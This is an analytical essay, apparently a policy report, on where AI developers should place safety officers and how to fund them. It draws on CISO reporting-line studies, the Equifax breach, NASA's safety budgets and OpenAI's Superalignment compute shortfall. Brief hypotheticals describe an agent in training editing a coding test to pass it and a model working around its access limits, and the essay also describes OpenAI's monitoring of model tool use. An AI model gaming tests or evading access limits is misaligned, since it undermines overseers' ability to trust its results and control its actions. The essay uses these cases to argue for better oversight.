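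The two executives can also disagree about data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?*, an opinion piece by a breach investigator, argues that a good CIO wants as much valuable data as possible, while a good CISO wants to hold only what the company can afford to secure. A CIO who supervises the CISO controls which rules the CISO can apply. When a company won't explain a breach, the investigator first checks who its CISO reports to. That may be a useful habit, but breach investigators rarely visit companies that haven't had a breach, so they can't tell how many of those companies have the same reporting structure.

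The CISO may also have more to lose than the CIO. US authorities took legal action against security chiefs personally in the Uber and SolarWinds cases, so a CISO can be held responsible for a weakness that a superior chose not to fix.

There is a respectable case for leaving the CISO in the technology department. A CISO there hears about new systems while they are still being designed, knows which old ones are likely to break, and can talk directly to the engineer who has to install a fix. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025), from a research firm that advises security chiefs, adds that technology departments are used to running large programmes, which a legal department may not be. The rest of the company tends to see computing and security as one combined cost, so IANS thinks the CIO and CISO should settle their trade-offs directly.

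IANS also sees disadvantages in placing the CISO inside IT. Other departments may dismiss the CISO as a technician, and the CISO may have no say over paper records or software that those departments bought for themselves. IANS concludes that no reporting line is right for every company, though it tells CISOs to avoid a superior who insists on approving every warning before it goes higher.

Moving the CISO out of the technology department can therefore make a flaw easier to report but harder to fix. Which effect is larger depends on the company and can't be determined from the organisation chart alone.

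### Where CISOs report now

The newest survey covers CISOs' rank better than their reporting lines. IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search polled more than 660 CISOs in the US and Canada in 2025. According to IT Brew's *IANS* (2026), 46% had executive titles, and the rest were split evenly between vice-presidents and directors. At large companies, the share with executive titles rose from a third in 2023 to 47% in 2025. But CISOs with executive titles may still report to the CIO.

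The best recent figures on reporting lines come from IANS's August 2025 guide, which draws on the previous edition of the survey and does not give the sample size. Most CISOs still reported into a technical function. Among those with executive titles, 35% reported to the chief executive at companies with revenue of up to $1 billion, but only 12% did at larger ones. Among director-level CISOs at the larger companies, 3% reported to the chief executive, and more than a third were at least three layers below the top executives. Fewer than half of CISOs at large companies have executive titles, so probably less than a tenth of all CISOs at these companies report to the chief executive. Infosecurity Magazine also cites surveys by ISACA, a professional association, in which over 30% of security professionals came under the CIO.

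Both sponsors of the main survey stand to gain from the rise of the CISO, since IANS sells advice to security chiefs and Artico Search finds them jobs. The respondents also have an interest. Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* reports that CISOs widely regard an executive title as essential for influencing the business, but people in most professions would probably say something similar about their own roles.

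Rank can still affect when a CISO hears about a decision. Nick Kakolowski, who runs CISO research at IANS, gave IT Brew the example of an acquisition. A director-level CISO typically learns of the purchase afterwards and has to connect the new systems safely, while an executive-level CISO can join the discussions beforehand, when a security problem might still lower the price or change the plan.

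### The survey that found 46% higher losses

People who want CISOs out of the technology department often cite a figure from 2014. The American retailer Target had suffered a huge breach in autumn 2013 and had just hired Brad Maiorino as its new security chief, reporting to the CIO. Two security commentators, Stephen Northcutt and Shawn Henry, argued that reporting to the CIO made a CISO less effective. A third, John Pescatore, saw "zero real-world correlation" between security and reporting to the CIO.

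CSO's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) answered Pescatore with results from the 2014 Global State of Information Security Survey, which the accounting firm PwC conducted with *CSO* and *CIO* magazines. The survey had more than 9,000 respondents worldwide. Organisations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The 2013 survey had found a difference in the same direction.

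The column was in a magazine that co-sponsored the survey, and it describes no adjustment for the kinds of company in each group. A sample of 9,000 makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't correct for other differences between the groups, the most obvious of which is size. Small companies have less money to lose, and their CISOs more often report to the chief executive because there are fewer layers of management.

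An invented example shows how much this could matter. Each of 100 small companies loses $1 million a year to security incidents, and each of 100 large ones loses $3 million, no matter whom the CISO reports to. The CISO reports to the chief executive at 35 of the small companies and 12 of the large ones, in line with IANS's figures for executive-level CISOs, and to the CIO at all the others.

| CISO reports to | Small companies | Large companies | Average loss |
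|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 35 | 12 | $1.51 million |
| CIO | 65 | 88 | $2.15 million |

Average losses are 42% higher when the security chief reports to the CIO, although the reporting line has no effect in this example. The real survey may have had a different mix of companies, and some of its 46% difference may be a genuine effect of the reporting line. Without results for companies of similar size, nobody can tell how much.

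Respondents also had to estimate their own organisation's losses, and many companies do not know what an incident cost them or whether they found every incident. A self-reported survey can show that two things occur together in the answers, which is a reason to look for better evidence but a poor basis for redesigning a company.

### Technology executives near the top

Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, used public records of breaches from 2003 to 2008. They found that breaches were less likely at companies with a technology executive in the top management team. Breaches were also less likely where that executive had a higher salary, or did well on bonuses and shares compared with other executives.

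*Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (Kwon, 2010) contains an earlier version of the study and describes the method in detail. Kwon searched news reports for breaches at 1,462 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies of all sizes, and found 232 incidents. Kwon counted a company as having a technology executive in top management if one appeared in a database of its five to nine leading executives the year before, and 283 companies met that test at some point. Using the previous year helps to rule out executives whom a company promoted because of the breach.

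Kwon then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with each factor. Companies with a technology executive had about 31% lower odds of a breach (the coefficient was −0.37, and e^−0.37 is about 0.69). But the standard error was 0.215, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% lower odds to 5% higher odds. The model controlled for each company's profitability and how heavily its industry used computers, but not for the company's size.

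The thesis has a firmer result for weaknesses in computer controls, which a company's outside auditors must review each year. The odds of such a weakness were about half as high at companies with a technology executive in top management (coefficient −0.73). This result depends less on what the company noticed or the press reported, because auditors look for weaknesses whether or not an attacker has exploited them.

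Some of the pay results are hard to believe. In one version of the breach model, the coefficient on the gap in bonus and share pay was −64.69, which would mean that raising the gap by a tenth of the technology executive's own pay cuts the odds of a breach by 99.8%. The model is probably fitting the quirks of a few companies.

The study is also limited in a more basic way on the question of reporting lines, because its "technology executives" include CIOs as well as CISOs. A company whose CIO sits in top management, with the CISO two levels below, counts the same as one whose CISO sits in top management. The first company may have the arrangement that critics of CIO reporting object to. The result gives some support to having someone with technical knowledge and high standing near the top, but it can't show whether the CISO should report to the CIO.

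Later research on technology leadership is mixed. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found fewer at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise. It argues that several top executives share responsibility for the risk and that none can reduce it alone. Istari's *The Impact of CIO Characteristics on Data Breaches*, a security company's summary of an academic paper, reports that companies that publicly disclose having a CIO are more likely to suffer a breach. The risk was lower where the CIO had a technology background or longer experience as a CIO. The link between disclosing a CIO and suffering a breach seems to conflict with Kwon's result, although companies that disclose a CIO may simply have more data worth stealing.

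### When a breach changes the organisation chart

Companies often appoint a CISO after a breach, as Target did with Maiorino. Gao's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (2023), found that S&P 1500 companies were more likely to have a CISO in top management if they had suffered data breaches, or if others in their industry had already appointed one. A simple comparison of companies with and without a senior CISO is therefore partly a comparison of companies with and without a recent breach.

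If companies promote their CISOs after a breach, a useful promotion can look harmful. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are careless and have a 20% chance of a breach each year, and half are careful and have a 5% chance. Every company that suffers a breach promotes its CISO, and the promotion has no effect on its risk. About 100 careless companies and 25 careful ones promote someone. In the following year, 17% of those 125 companies have another breach, compared with 12% of the rest. Even if promotion had cut each company's risk by a quarter, the promoted group would still have a slightly higher breach rate, at just under 13%.

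Exposure to attack has a similar effect. Kakolowski told IT Brew that companies that see security as important to the whole business raise the CISO's rank, while those with less technology or less valuable data keep a director-level CISO. The first group would probably attract more attackers whatever its CISO's rank.

These biases work against Kwon and colleagues' finding of fewer breaches at companies with senior technology executives, so the finding may understate a real benefit. But a well-run company may be better at both choosing its top team and installing software updates, which would bias the result the other way. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, explored CISO hires made between 2010 and 2014. Data on hires can show how companies fill the post, but cannot by themselves show whether fewer breaches followed.

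The number of known breaches also depends on how hard a company looks for them. *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) found that a good relationship between a company's auditors and its security staff led to more reported weaknesses and more detected incidents. The relationship was better where the CISO reported outside the IT department. This evidence suggests that an independent CISO indirectly raises the number of recorded incidents, which the researchers treat as a sign of success. Gao's thesis wrongly describes the study as linking independence to fewer weaknesses.

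Suppose a company has ten break-ins a year and notices four of them. It gives its CISO more independence, and then has eight break-ins a year and notices six. The company is safer, but its count of recorded break-ins has risen by half. An AI developer that starts reading its agents' logs properly can expect a similar rise in recorded incidents. If its board judged the officer in charge of model behaviour by the number of reported incidents, it would reward that officer for not looking for them.

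Companies also have some choice over when to tell the public about a breach. In a second part of the thesis, Gao studied listed companies that had suffered breaches and found that they notified the US securities regulator sooner when their technology executives earned more, and later when their other executives earned more. When directors had cybersecurity experience, the first link was weaker and the second was stronger.

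Recent research on CISOs in top management has mostly moved away from breaches. *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* (2025) finds that they help companies innovate, partly because good security lets a company adopt risky technologies such as cloud computing with more confidence. This helps answer the complaint that safety staff only slow things down, but it does not show that customers' data is any safer.

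The third part of Gao's thesis does record whom the CISO reports to, across nearly 13,000 quarterly observations from 2016 to 2020. It measures "security awareness" by counting security-related words in executives' presentations to investors. Companies that used more of these words had lower operating income, but the difference was smaller where the CISO reported outside IT. The outcome measured is again profit, and the sample excludes IT companies, the ones most like AI developers.

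*What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?*, a review of academic and practitioner literature, still lists the CISO's legitimacy among top executives and the right accountability for incidents as needing more research.

### Equifax: a security chief outside the technology department

Equifax, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, announced in September 2017 that hackers had taken personal information on 143 million people, a figure that later rose to 148 million, or 56% of American adults. At the time of the breach, its security chief, Susan Mauldin, reported to the chief legal officer, not the CIO, according to SANS's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack*, a commentary from a security training organisation. About ten years earlier, the security chief had reported to the CIO, but the two did not get on, so the company changed the reporting line.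 The new arrangement remained after both had left.

The attackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications. A fix was available in March 2017, about two months before they got in. The security staff circulated a warning telling whoever was responsible for the software to install the fix within 48 hours. That was the technology department's job, but nobody installed it on the system that handled consumers' disputes about their credit files. The security staff's scan missed the vulnerable copy.

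The US House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, who called the breach entirely preventable. They found that Equifax had no clear lines of authority in its IT management, which led to an "execution gap" between developing policy and carrying it out. They concluded that this gap kept the company from putting security measures in place fully and on time.

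Equifax had also let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring its most important web domains. Monitoring equipment needs a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic. One certificate had been out of date for 19 months, so Equifax could not see the data leaving. The attack lasted 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018).

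The investigators blamed rapid growth and a collection of old, custom-built systems that were hard to secure, as well as organisational structure. Even a CIO and a security chief who worked well together might have missed one copy of Struts among those systems. The staff reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents but conducted transcribed interviews with only three former employees, and they judged Equifax's decisions already knowing that a breach had followed. Equifax told Fortune that the report contained "significant inaccuracies" and that the company had not had enough time to review it. *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018), by the Democratic staffs of the House Oversight and Science Committees, said the investigation had confirmed earlier findings, and complained mainly that the investigation disregarded the reforms Democrats wanted.

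The SANS commentator thinks the ultimate cause was that the security chief did not report to the CIO, which left their departments barely communicating. The case counts against the idea that taking security out of the technology department is enough. But Equifax had already tried having the security chief report to the CIO, and abandoned it because the two executives could not work together. In 2017 their only shared superior was the chief executive, who was unlikely to check whether someone had updated a disputes page. After the breach Equifax changed its structure, as other companies had done after attacks, and hired a new security chief who would report directly to the chief executive.

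OpenAI had a similar gap before the Hugging Face breach, when the leaders of the response did not know what colleagues had already seen. An officer outside the research department could likewise warn that a model had learned to work around its access limits, and then find that no one in research was responsible for retraining it. At Equifax, the flaw stayed open even after an instruction to fix it went out. Each kind of repair needs a named person responsible for it, a deadline, and a way for the officer to check the model or system afterwards.

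### Weaker evidence than the banks offer

The evidence on security chiefs is weaker than the evidence on bank risk officers, even though its samples are much larger. The bank comparison covered only 13 banks, but it recorded the reporting line and used share prices, which are public. In security, the large survey relied on respondents' own loss figures, Kwon and colleagues did not separate CISOs from CIOs, and Gao measured profit. Steinbart and colleagues come closest, but they link the reporting line to incidents only through the CISO's relationship with the auditors. None of the security studies could draw on a legal mandate like the one in the Dodd-Frank Act.

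Breaches are a better outcome to study than share prices in one respect, because they reflect harm to outsiders, which share prices mostly do not. The Equifax breach mainly harmed consumers, many of whom had never chosen to deal with the company. An AI company would therefore learn more from a good study of security chiefs than from another study of bank returns.

The case against having a CISO report to the CIO is reasonable, but for now it rests mostly on incentives. A CIO who controls both the schedule and the list of repairs has a motive to postpone some of them. The same reasoning applies to a head of research who wants the next model out on time. But nobody has measured how much harm the arrangement causes, and a company that moves its officer for model-behaviour risk out of research should expect to work hard to keep that officer in close contact with the people who train the models.

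## Who controls the money, staff and computing power

An officer responsible for model behaviour can report to the board and still depend on the head of research for staff and computer chips. Suppose the officer wants to test a new model for deception, which needs 500 chips for a week, and the head of research replies that none will be free until after the launch. The test will then come too late to affect the decision to launch, even though nobody has overruled the officer or hidden anything from the directors.

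Budget authority is the power to decide how much money, staff and computing power a function gets and how it uses them. The size of a budget is a poor guide to who has that power. A safety team with $20 million a year does not control its own spending if a product head has to approve every hire and contract, and it has no protection from cuts if the finance chief can take back half the money in a bad quarter. A team with $5 million that nobody outside it can cut or redirect for three years could afford less, but it could investigate something its colleagues would prefer to leave alone.

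An officer who depends on a colleague's budget may lack the staff or computing power to find a problem, and can then honestly tell the board that there is no evidence of one. An officer who depends on a superior for pay may instead find a problem but keep quiet to protect a bonus.

### How the space shuttle programme paid for its own safety checks

NASA has struggled for most of its history with the question of who should control the resources for safety work. Its shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam, and part of its argument concerns who paid for safety work.

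The shuttle had formally independent oversight from a safety office at NASA headquarters, which set policy, monitored unusual events and signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But most of the safety staff who supported the shuttle belonged to NASA's regional centres, and the shuttle programme bought their services, so its funding affected how much safety work it could buy. The investigators wrote that programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

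This left the safety staff unable to do detailed analysis of their own. They could approve what the shuttle's engineers told them, or argue in a committee against people who almost always had more information. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model meant for debris 400 times smaller, and the safety staff in the key meetings said very little. The investigators thought that in a stronger safety culture, experts would have had the authority to test how hard a hit the wing-edge panels could take. The investigators ran such tests themselves after the accident.

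The engineers assessing the damage asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. A separate budget would have helped the engineers only if it had come with the power to order the photographs. The investigators worked backwards from a disaster, which can make any weakness in an organisation look like a cause.

But NASA had heard this criticism long before it lost the shuttle *Columbia*. In the early 1960s the human space flight programme funded the agency's reliability office, which was gone from the organisation chart by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, a commission called for an independent safety office with enough staff of its own, whose head would report directly to the head of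 NASA. NASA created the office, but safety work across the agency still depended on programmes and centres for money. In 1990 Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, recommended central funding, but NASA did not adopt it. By the time *Columbia* was lost, NASA had had a senior safety executive at headquarters for more than 16 years, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the inspection of its own work.

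Safety projects had little protection from cuts either. In March 2000 NASA presented Congress with a set of shuttle safety upgrades, due for completion by 2008. It later deferred or failed to approve all but a few of them, because its leaders accepted upgrades only if they were affordable.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would set the technical standards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have the sole right to grant exceptions. NASA had granted exceptions for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those exceptions had gone ten years without review. The investigators also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

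They drew partly on the US Navy's submarine programmes, which keep technical and funding authority over safety separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that checks Air Force rockets before launch and faces no cost or schedule pressure. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may have flown different rockets, so the difference does not show how much separate funding contributed.

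### What NASA changed

The shuttle flew again in July 2005. The accident investigators had made 29 recommendations and considered 15 of them critical before another flight. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) checked NASA's progress on those 15 and found that it had met 12, as Kestenbaum (2005) reported for NPR. Seven of the group's members were less satisfied. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen and colleagues (2005) warned that judging the items one at a time could leave an impression of accomplishment that was not the full picture.

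NASA eventually separated technical authority from programme authority. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* explains that technical authority passes from the head of the agency through the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer to people at the centres. Technical authority also has its own budget line, which, according to NASA's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, pays for the headquarters safety office, an engineering and safety centre, and a group that independently verifies NASA's work, among other things.

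NASA only partly separates safety funding from project funding. Its *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) states that the agency has no single budget line for safety oversight and spreads the amounts across programme, project and mission support budgets. This arrangement has some merit, because a safety engineer inside a project can catch a fault while the design is still easy to change. But that engineer depends on the project's money, so an independent check has to be paid for from outside the project.

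The separate budget line has its own weakness, because it is easy to single out for cuts. The White House's 2026 request would have cut it from $196.1 million in 2024 to $69.6 million.

| | 2024 | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | $196.1 million | $69.6 million | −65% |
| All of NASA | $24.9 billion | $18.8 billion | −24% |
| Exploration | $7.6 billion | $8.3 billion | +9% |

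The technical authority's share of NASA's budget would have fallen from 0.79% to 0.37% while spending on exploration, which includes the new crewed Moon missions, went up. A reader's published highlights from the *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* include a plan to "significantly reduce and restructure" the engineering and safety centre and the verification group. Central funding had made these bodies independent of the programme managers, but left them exposed to cuts from above.

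Congress did not adopt the overall cut. *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, a chapter of the president's 2027 budget, again requests $18.8 billion and describes this as 23% less than Congress enacted for 2026. The total does not show how much the technical authority received. A vote in Congress also does not fully protect an organisation if its managers can shrink it before the vote. *Science Committee Democratic Staff Report Reveals Details on NASA's Illegal Implementation*, a partisan account from House Science Committee Democrats, accuses NASA of acting on the proposed cuts in 2025 without Congress's approval. GAO, the auditor that criticised NASA's safety funding in 1990, reports that the agency lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, under a government-wide order to reduce staff. Of 36 projects, 25 reported effects from the losses. NASA announced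 plans to resume hiring in February 2026.

Independent reviews of individual missions had weakened too. NASA had handed its standing review board process, in which groups of experts assess a project at set stages, to the directorates that run the missions. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025) found that documentation was poor and that the directorates completed some key steps late or not at all. It identified the lack of independent oversight after the handover as the likely reason.

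In its report for 2025, NASA's outside safety panel named technical authority, the workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, was one of the seven critics in 2005. The panel also praised NASA for improving its risk management in a turbulent year, so it did not regard the reforms as a failure.

### Security budgets

A security chief who reports to the CIO is in a similar position to the shuttle's safety staff if security money comes out of the technology budget. Suppose a CIO has $100 million, including $10 million for security, and must save $5 million without delaying projects that other departments expect. The CIO would be tempted to take it all from security, which would reduce the total budget by 5% but the security budget by half.

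Moving the security chief elsewhere could protect the $10 million, but probably not the money for repairs. That money tends to stay with the technology department, as the repair work did at Equifax, and a budget for finding problems is of limited use without money to fix them.

The studies of security chiefs' reporting lines did not measure budgets, so they do not show whether an independent security chief gets more money. A simple comparison of budgets would not show this either, because companies that promote their security chiefs would probably spend more on security anyway.

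### OpenAI's promise of 20%

At an AI developer, computing power can be scarcer than money. A safety team needs chips to run a model thousands of times, train altered copies of it and test safeguards. The research and product teams want the same chips.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, set up to find ways of controlling future systems more intelligent than people. The company publicly pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", for use over four years. By May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that amount.

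The team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The executives in charge of building more capable models therefore helped decide how much work the team studying the dangers of such models could do. The team published a study of how a weaker model might control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

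The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. But Leike said publicly when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, reported his wider complaint that safety had come second to products. OODA Loop carried a team member's similar account of refused requests, though that person may also have been one of Kahn's sources. Together, these accounts make the shortfall credible, but its exact size is unknown.

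The timing of the shortage is less certain. Five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. The sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. If so, the team's resources depended on one person's standing with the chief executive and were unprotected once he lost it.

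The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the chips OpenAI had in July 2023. A company with 100 units of annual computing power could promise a team 20 units and deliver 5 a year for four years. If the company's capacity doubled every year, it would keep its promise even though the team's share fell from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

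A shortfall in computing power can reduce the number of experiments a safety team completes and make some experiments impossible. In a hypothetical example, a team plans 400 experiments, expecting 20% of a cluster of 10,000 chips. It receives 5%, which is 500 chips instead of 2,000, and completes only 100 experiments. If only one of the 400 would reveal a dangerous flaw, and the team can't tell which, it has a 75% chance of missing the flaw. Choosing well which experiments to run first would improve the odds. But however long it waits, the team can't use its 500 chips to run an experiment that needs 1,000 at once, perhaps to retrain a full-sized model.

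The directors would then see the results of 100 experiments, possibly all reassuring. They should also see the list of 300 experiments the team did not run, because otherwise they can't tell a safe model from one the team has barely tested.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it. A team can also shrink without a formal cut. In August 2024, a former researcher estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

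### What OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face breach

The figure of 20% appeared again in August 2026, with a different meaning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). If a company used 30% of its computing power for monitored inference, the monitoring would use an extra 6% of the company's original total, not 20%.

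OpenAI requires monitoring for every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all tool use by its more powerful Astra model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. Monitoring therefore increases with the amount of risky activity, and if the rule is enforced, a research team can't save computing power by skipping it.

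Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving, but finding out why it does so, and how to train it differently, takes separate research of the kind OpenAI promised to support in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act. OpenAI said it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment as well. It did not say how many staff, or how much computing power in total, so outsiders can't compare the effort with the earlier pledge or tell whether those staff later return to their old jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI also merged its safety and research teams under one leader in 2026. Many disputes over chips may therefore now end inside the research organisation.

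Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate excludes engineers' time and research delays. A chief financial officer who refuses a safety team's request should weigh costs like these against the money saved.

### Fixed shares, board budgets and launch charges

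A developer could protect its safety team's resources by promising the team a fixed share of computing power, having the board approve the team's budget, or charging each product launch for safety work. The table shows what a hypothetical safety team would receive under each method. In a normal year, the company has 1,000 units of computing power and launches four products, and all three methods give the team 100 units.

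| Situation | Fixed share of 10% | Board-approved budget of 100 units | Charge of 25 units per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Computing power doubles, still four launches | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Eight launches, same computing power | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Computing power halves, still four launches | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Computing power doubles, new models for internal use only | 200 | 100 | 0 |

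If a company reserves a fixed share of its computing power for safety work, the amount grows with the company without anyone having to ask. The amount also falls in a bad year, even if the company's models are as dangerous as before. The main difficulty is defining the share. OpenAI's experience suggests measuring it every quarter, against all the computing power the company used in that quarter. The company also needs a rule on what counts as safety work, or it could meet the target by relabelling its chatbot's filters. Other commitments to allocate resources, such as the one developers make when they sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice, need a similar measure so that people can check whether a company has kept them.

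If the board approves the team's budget, an executive who wants to cut the team must explain the cut to the directors. Board approval suits salaries and long research projects, which need steady funding. But a budget that was generous in January can be inadequate by December if the company's computing power doubles, and directors without their own staff will depend on executives to tell them. The accusations about NASA's cuts in 2025 suggest that the board should approve the officer's right to hire and spend as well as the total budget, because executives who control hiring can leave posts empty while the budget looks unchanged.

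A launch charge makes each product team pay for its own checks. The shuttle programme bought safety services in a similar way, but here someone outside the product team would set the amount, so the team could not choose a cheaper inspection. The safety team would still have a reason to approve launches, because it would lose a quarter of its resources if it blocked one of the four launches in a normal year. The company can avoid this by charging when a product team submits a model for review, whatever the result.

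Charging only for launches also raises no money to check models that are never released. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, for example, was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's monitoring requirement is a better pattern for the charge because it applies to training runs and evaluations.

Central funding and project funding work better together. The board can approve a budget for permanent staff and long-term research and revise it whenever the company's computing power changes substantially, while the budget for each training run, evaluation and launch covers its own testing and monitoring. The officer also needs a small reserve of chips for urgent tests, and the right to use it first and explain afterwards. An officer who needed 500 chips for a week could then run a test before a launch without asking the head of research.

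## Safety teams inside research or apart from it

An officer with a protected budget still has to find out about problems, and that depends partly on where the officer's staff work. Suppose an agent in training learns to pass a coding test by editing the test. A safety specialist who works beside the people running the training may notice this in the logs the same afternoon and suggest a change to the reward. A specialist in a separate department may read about it in a summary six weeks later, when the model is finished and the company has given customers a release date.

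A safety specialist inside research who asks to repeat six weeks of training is asking their own boss, the head of research, to miss a target. A bank's risk officer has the same problem when their superior profits from the trades. A specialist outside research can ask without fear, but the researchers may reply, sometimes rightly, that the outsider doesn't understand the training run.

For a warning to prevent harm, someone has to notice the problem in time, be willing to report it, and persuade the people who can fix it. Suppose, hypothetically, that specialists inside research notice 80% of serious problems in time, report 40% of those, and persuade their colleagues 60% of the time. They prevent 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 19%, of the problems. A separate team that notices 40%, reports 90% of those, and persuades people 30% of the time prevents about 11%. But if the head of research treats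 objectors so badly that the specialists report only 20% of what they notice, they prevent just under 10%, slightly less than the separate team.

### How risk specialists gain influence

Most of the research on what makes risk specialists persuasive comes from banks. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011), by the accounting scholar Anette Mikes, draws on two detailed case studies and 53 interviews at five other banks. Some risk departments focused on measuring risk ever more thoroughly. Others distrusted the models and instead gave top managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging problems. An officer for model behaviour lacks a bank's loss data, so will have to work more like the second group. Managers are more likely to act on an opinion if they know the person giving it, which is a reason to keep the officer's staff close to research.

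Mikes also worked with Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo to compare the risk departments of two British banks, which they called Saxon and Anglo. The two departments had equal influence in theory, but Saxon's staff took part in important work all over the bank, while people outside Anglo's risk department saw little of its staff. *How Experts Gain Influence* (2013) attributes the difference to what the specialists did. The influential ones looked for new uses for their expertise, built tools that spread it, learned from colleagues in other departments, and explained difficult results in person. An AI safety team could similarly write a deception test that researchers can run overnight, and go through the results with them in the morning.

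This study looked at influence, not losses, at two banks, and a risk manager can also become popular by approving things. Still, the study helps explain why the American banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer showed no clear fall in risk, since a law that creates the post can't make colleagues listen to whoever fills it.

How closely risk specialists need to work with the teams they oversee may depend on how quickly the risk changes, as Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes argued in *Managing Risks* (2012). At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, independent experts challenged the engineers' designs at occasional review meetings. Occasional meetings were enough because a spacecraft takes years to design and its main risks change slowly. A bank's risks can change with a single deal, so JP Morgan's private bank placed risk managers alongside the people doing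 the deals. Kaplan and Mikes warned that these managers can "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them. A model in training changes daily, so its risks are more like the bank's than the spacecraft's.

### Who leads safety at six developers

Twelve AI developers had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR. The policies all include some commitment to internal or external oversight, but a company can make such a commitment without naming the person responsible for it.

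The table covers six of the twelve. OpenAI's row describes the company as of August 2026. The other rows combine the frameworks in force in December 2025 with company statements from 2023 to 2025, so different people may now hold some of the posts. The frameworks are changing too. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own that August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

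| Developer | Named safety leader | Superior | Advisory group | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | Safety Advisory Group | How many staff Jain has for combining findings from different teams |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer | None stated for the safety role; shares the main decisions with the chief executive | No standing committee named; internal and outside experts comment | Who assesses Kaplan's work in the safety role |
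| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment; no accountable executive named in the framework | Not stated in the framework | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council | Who answers for a decision that a council approves |
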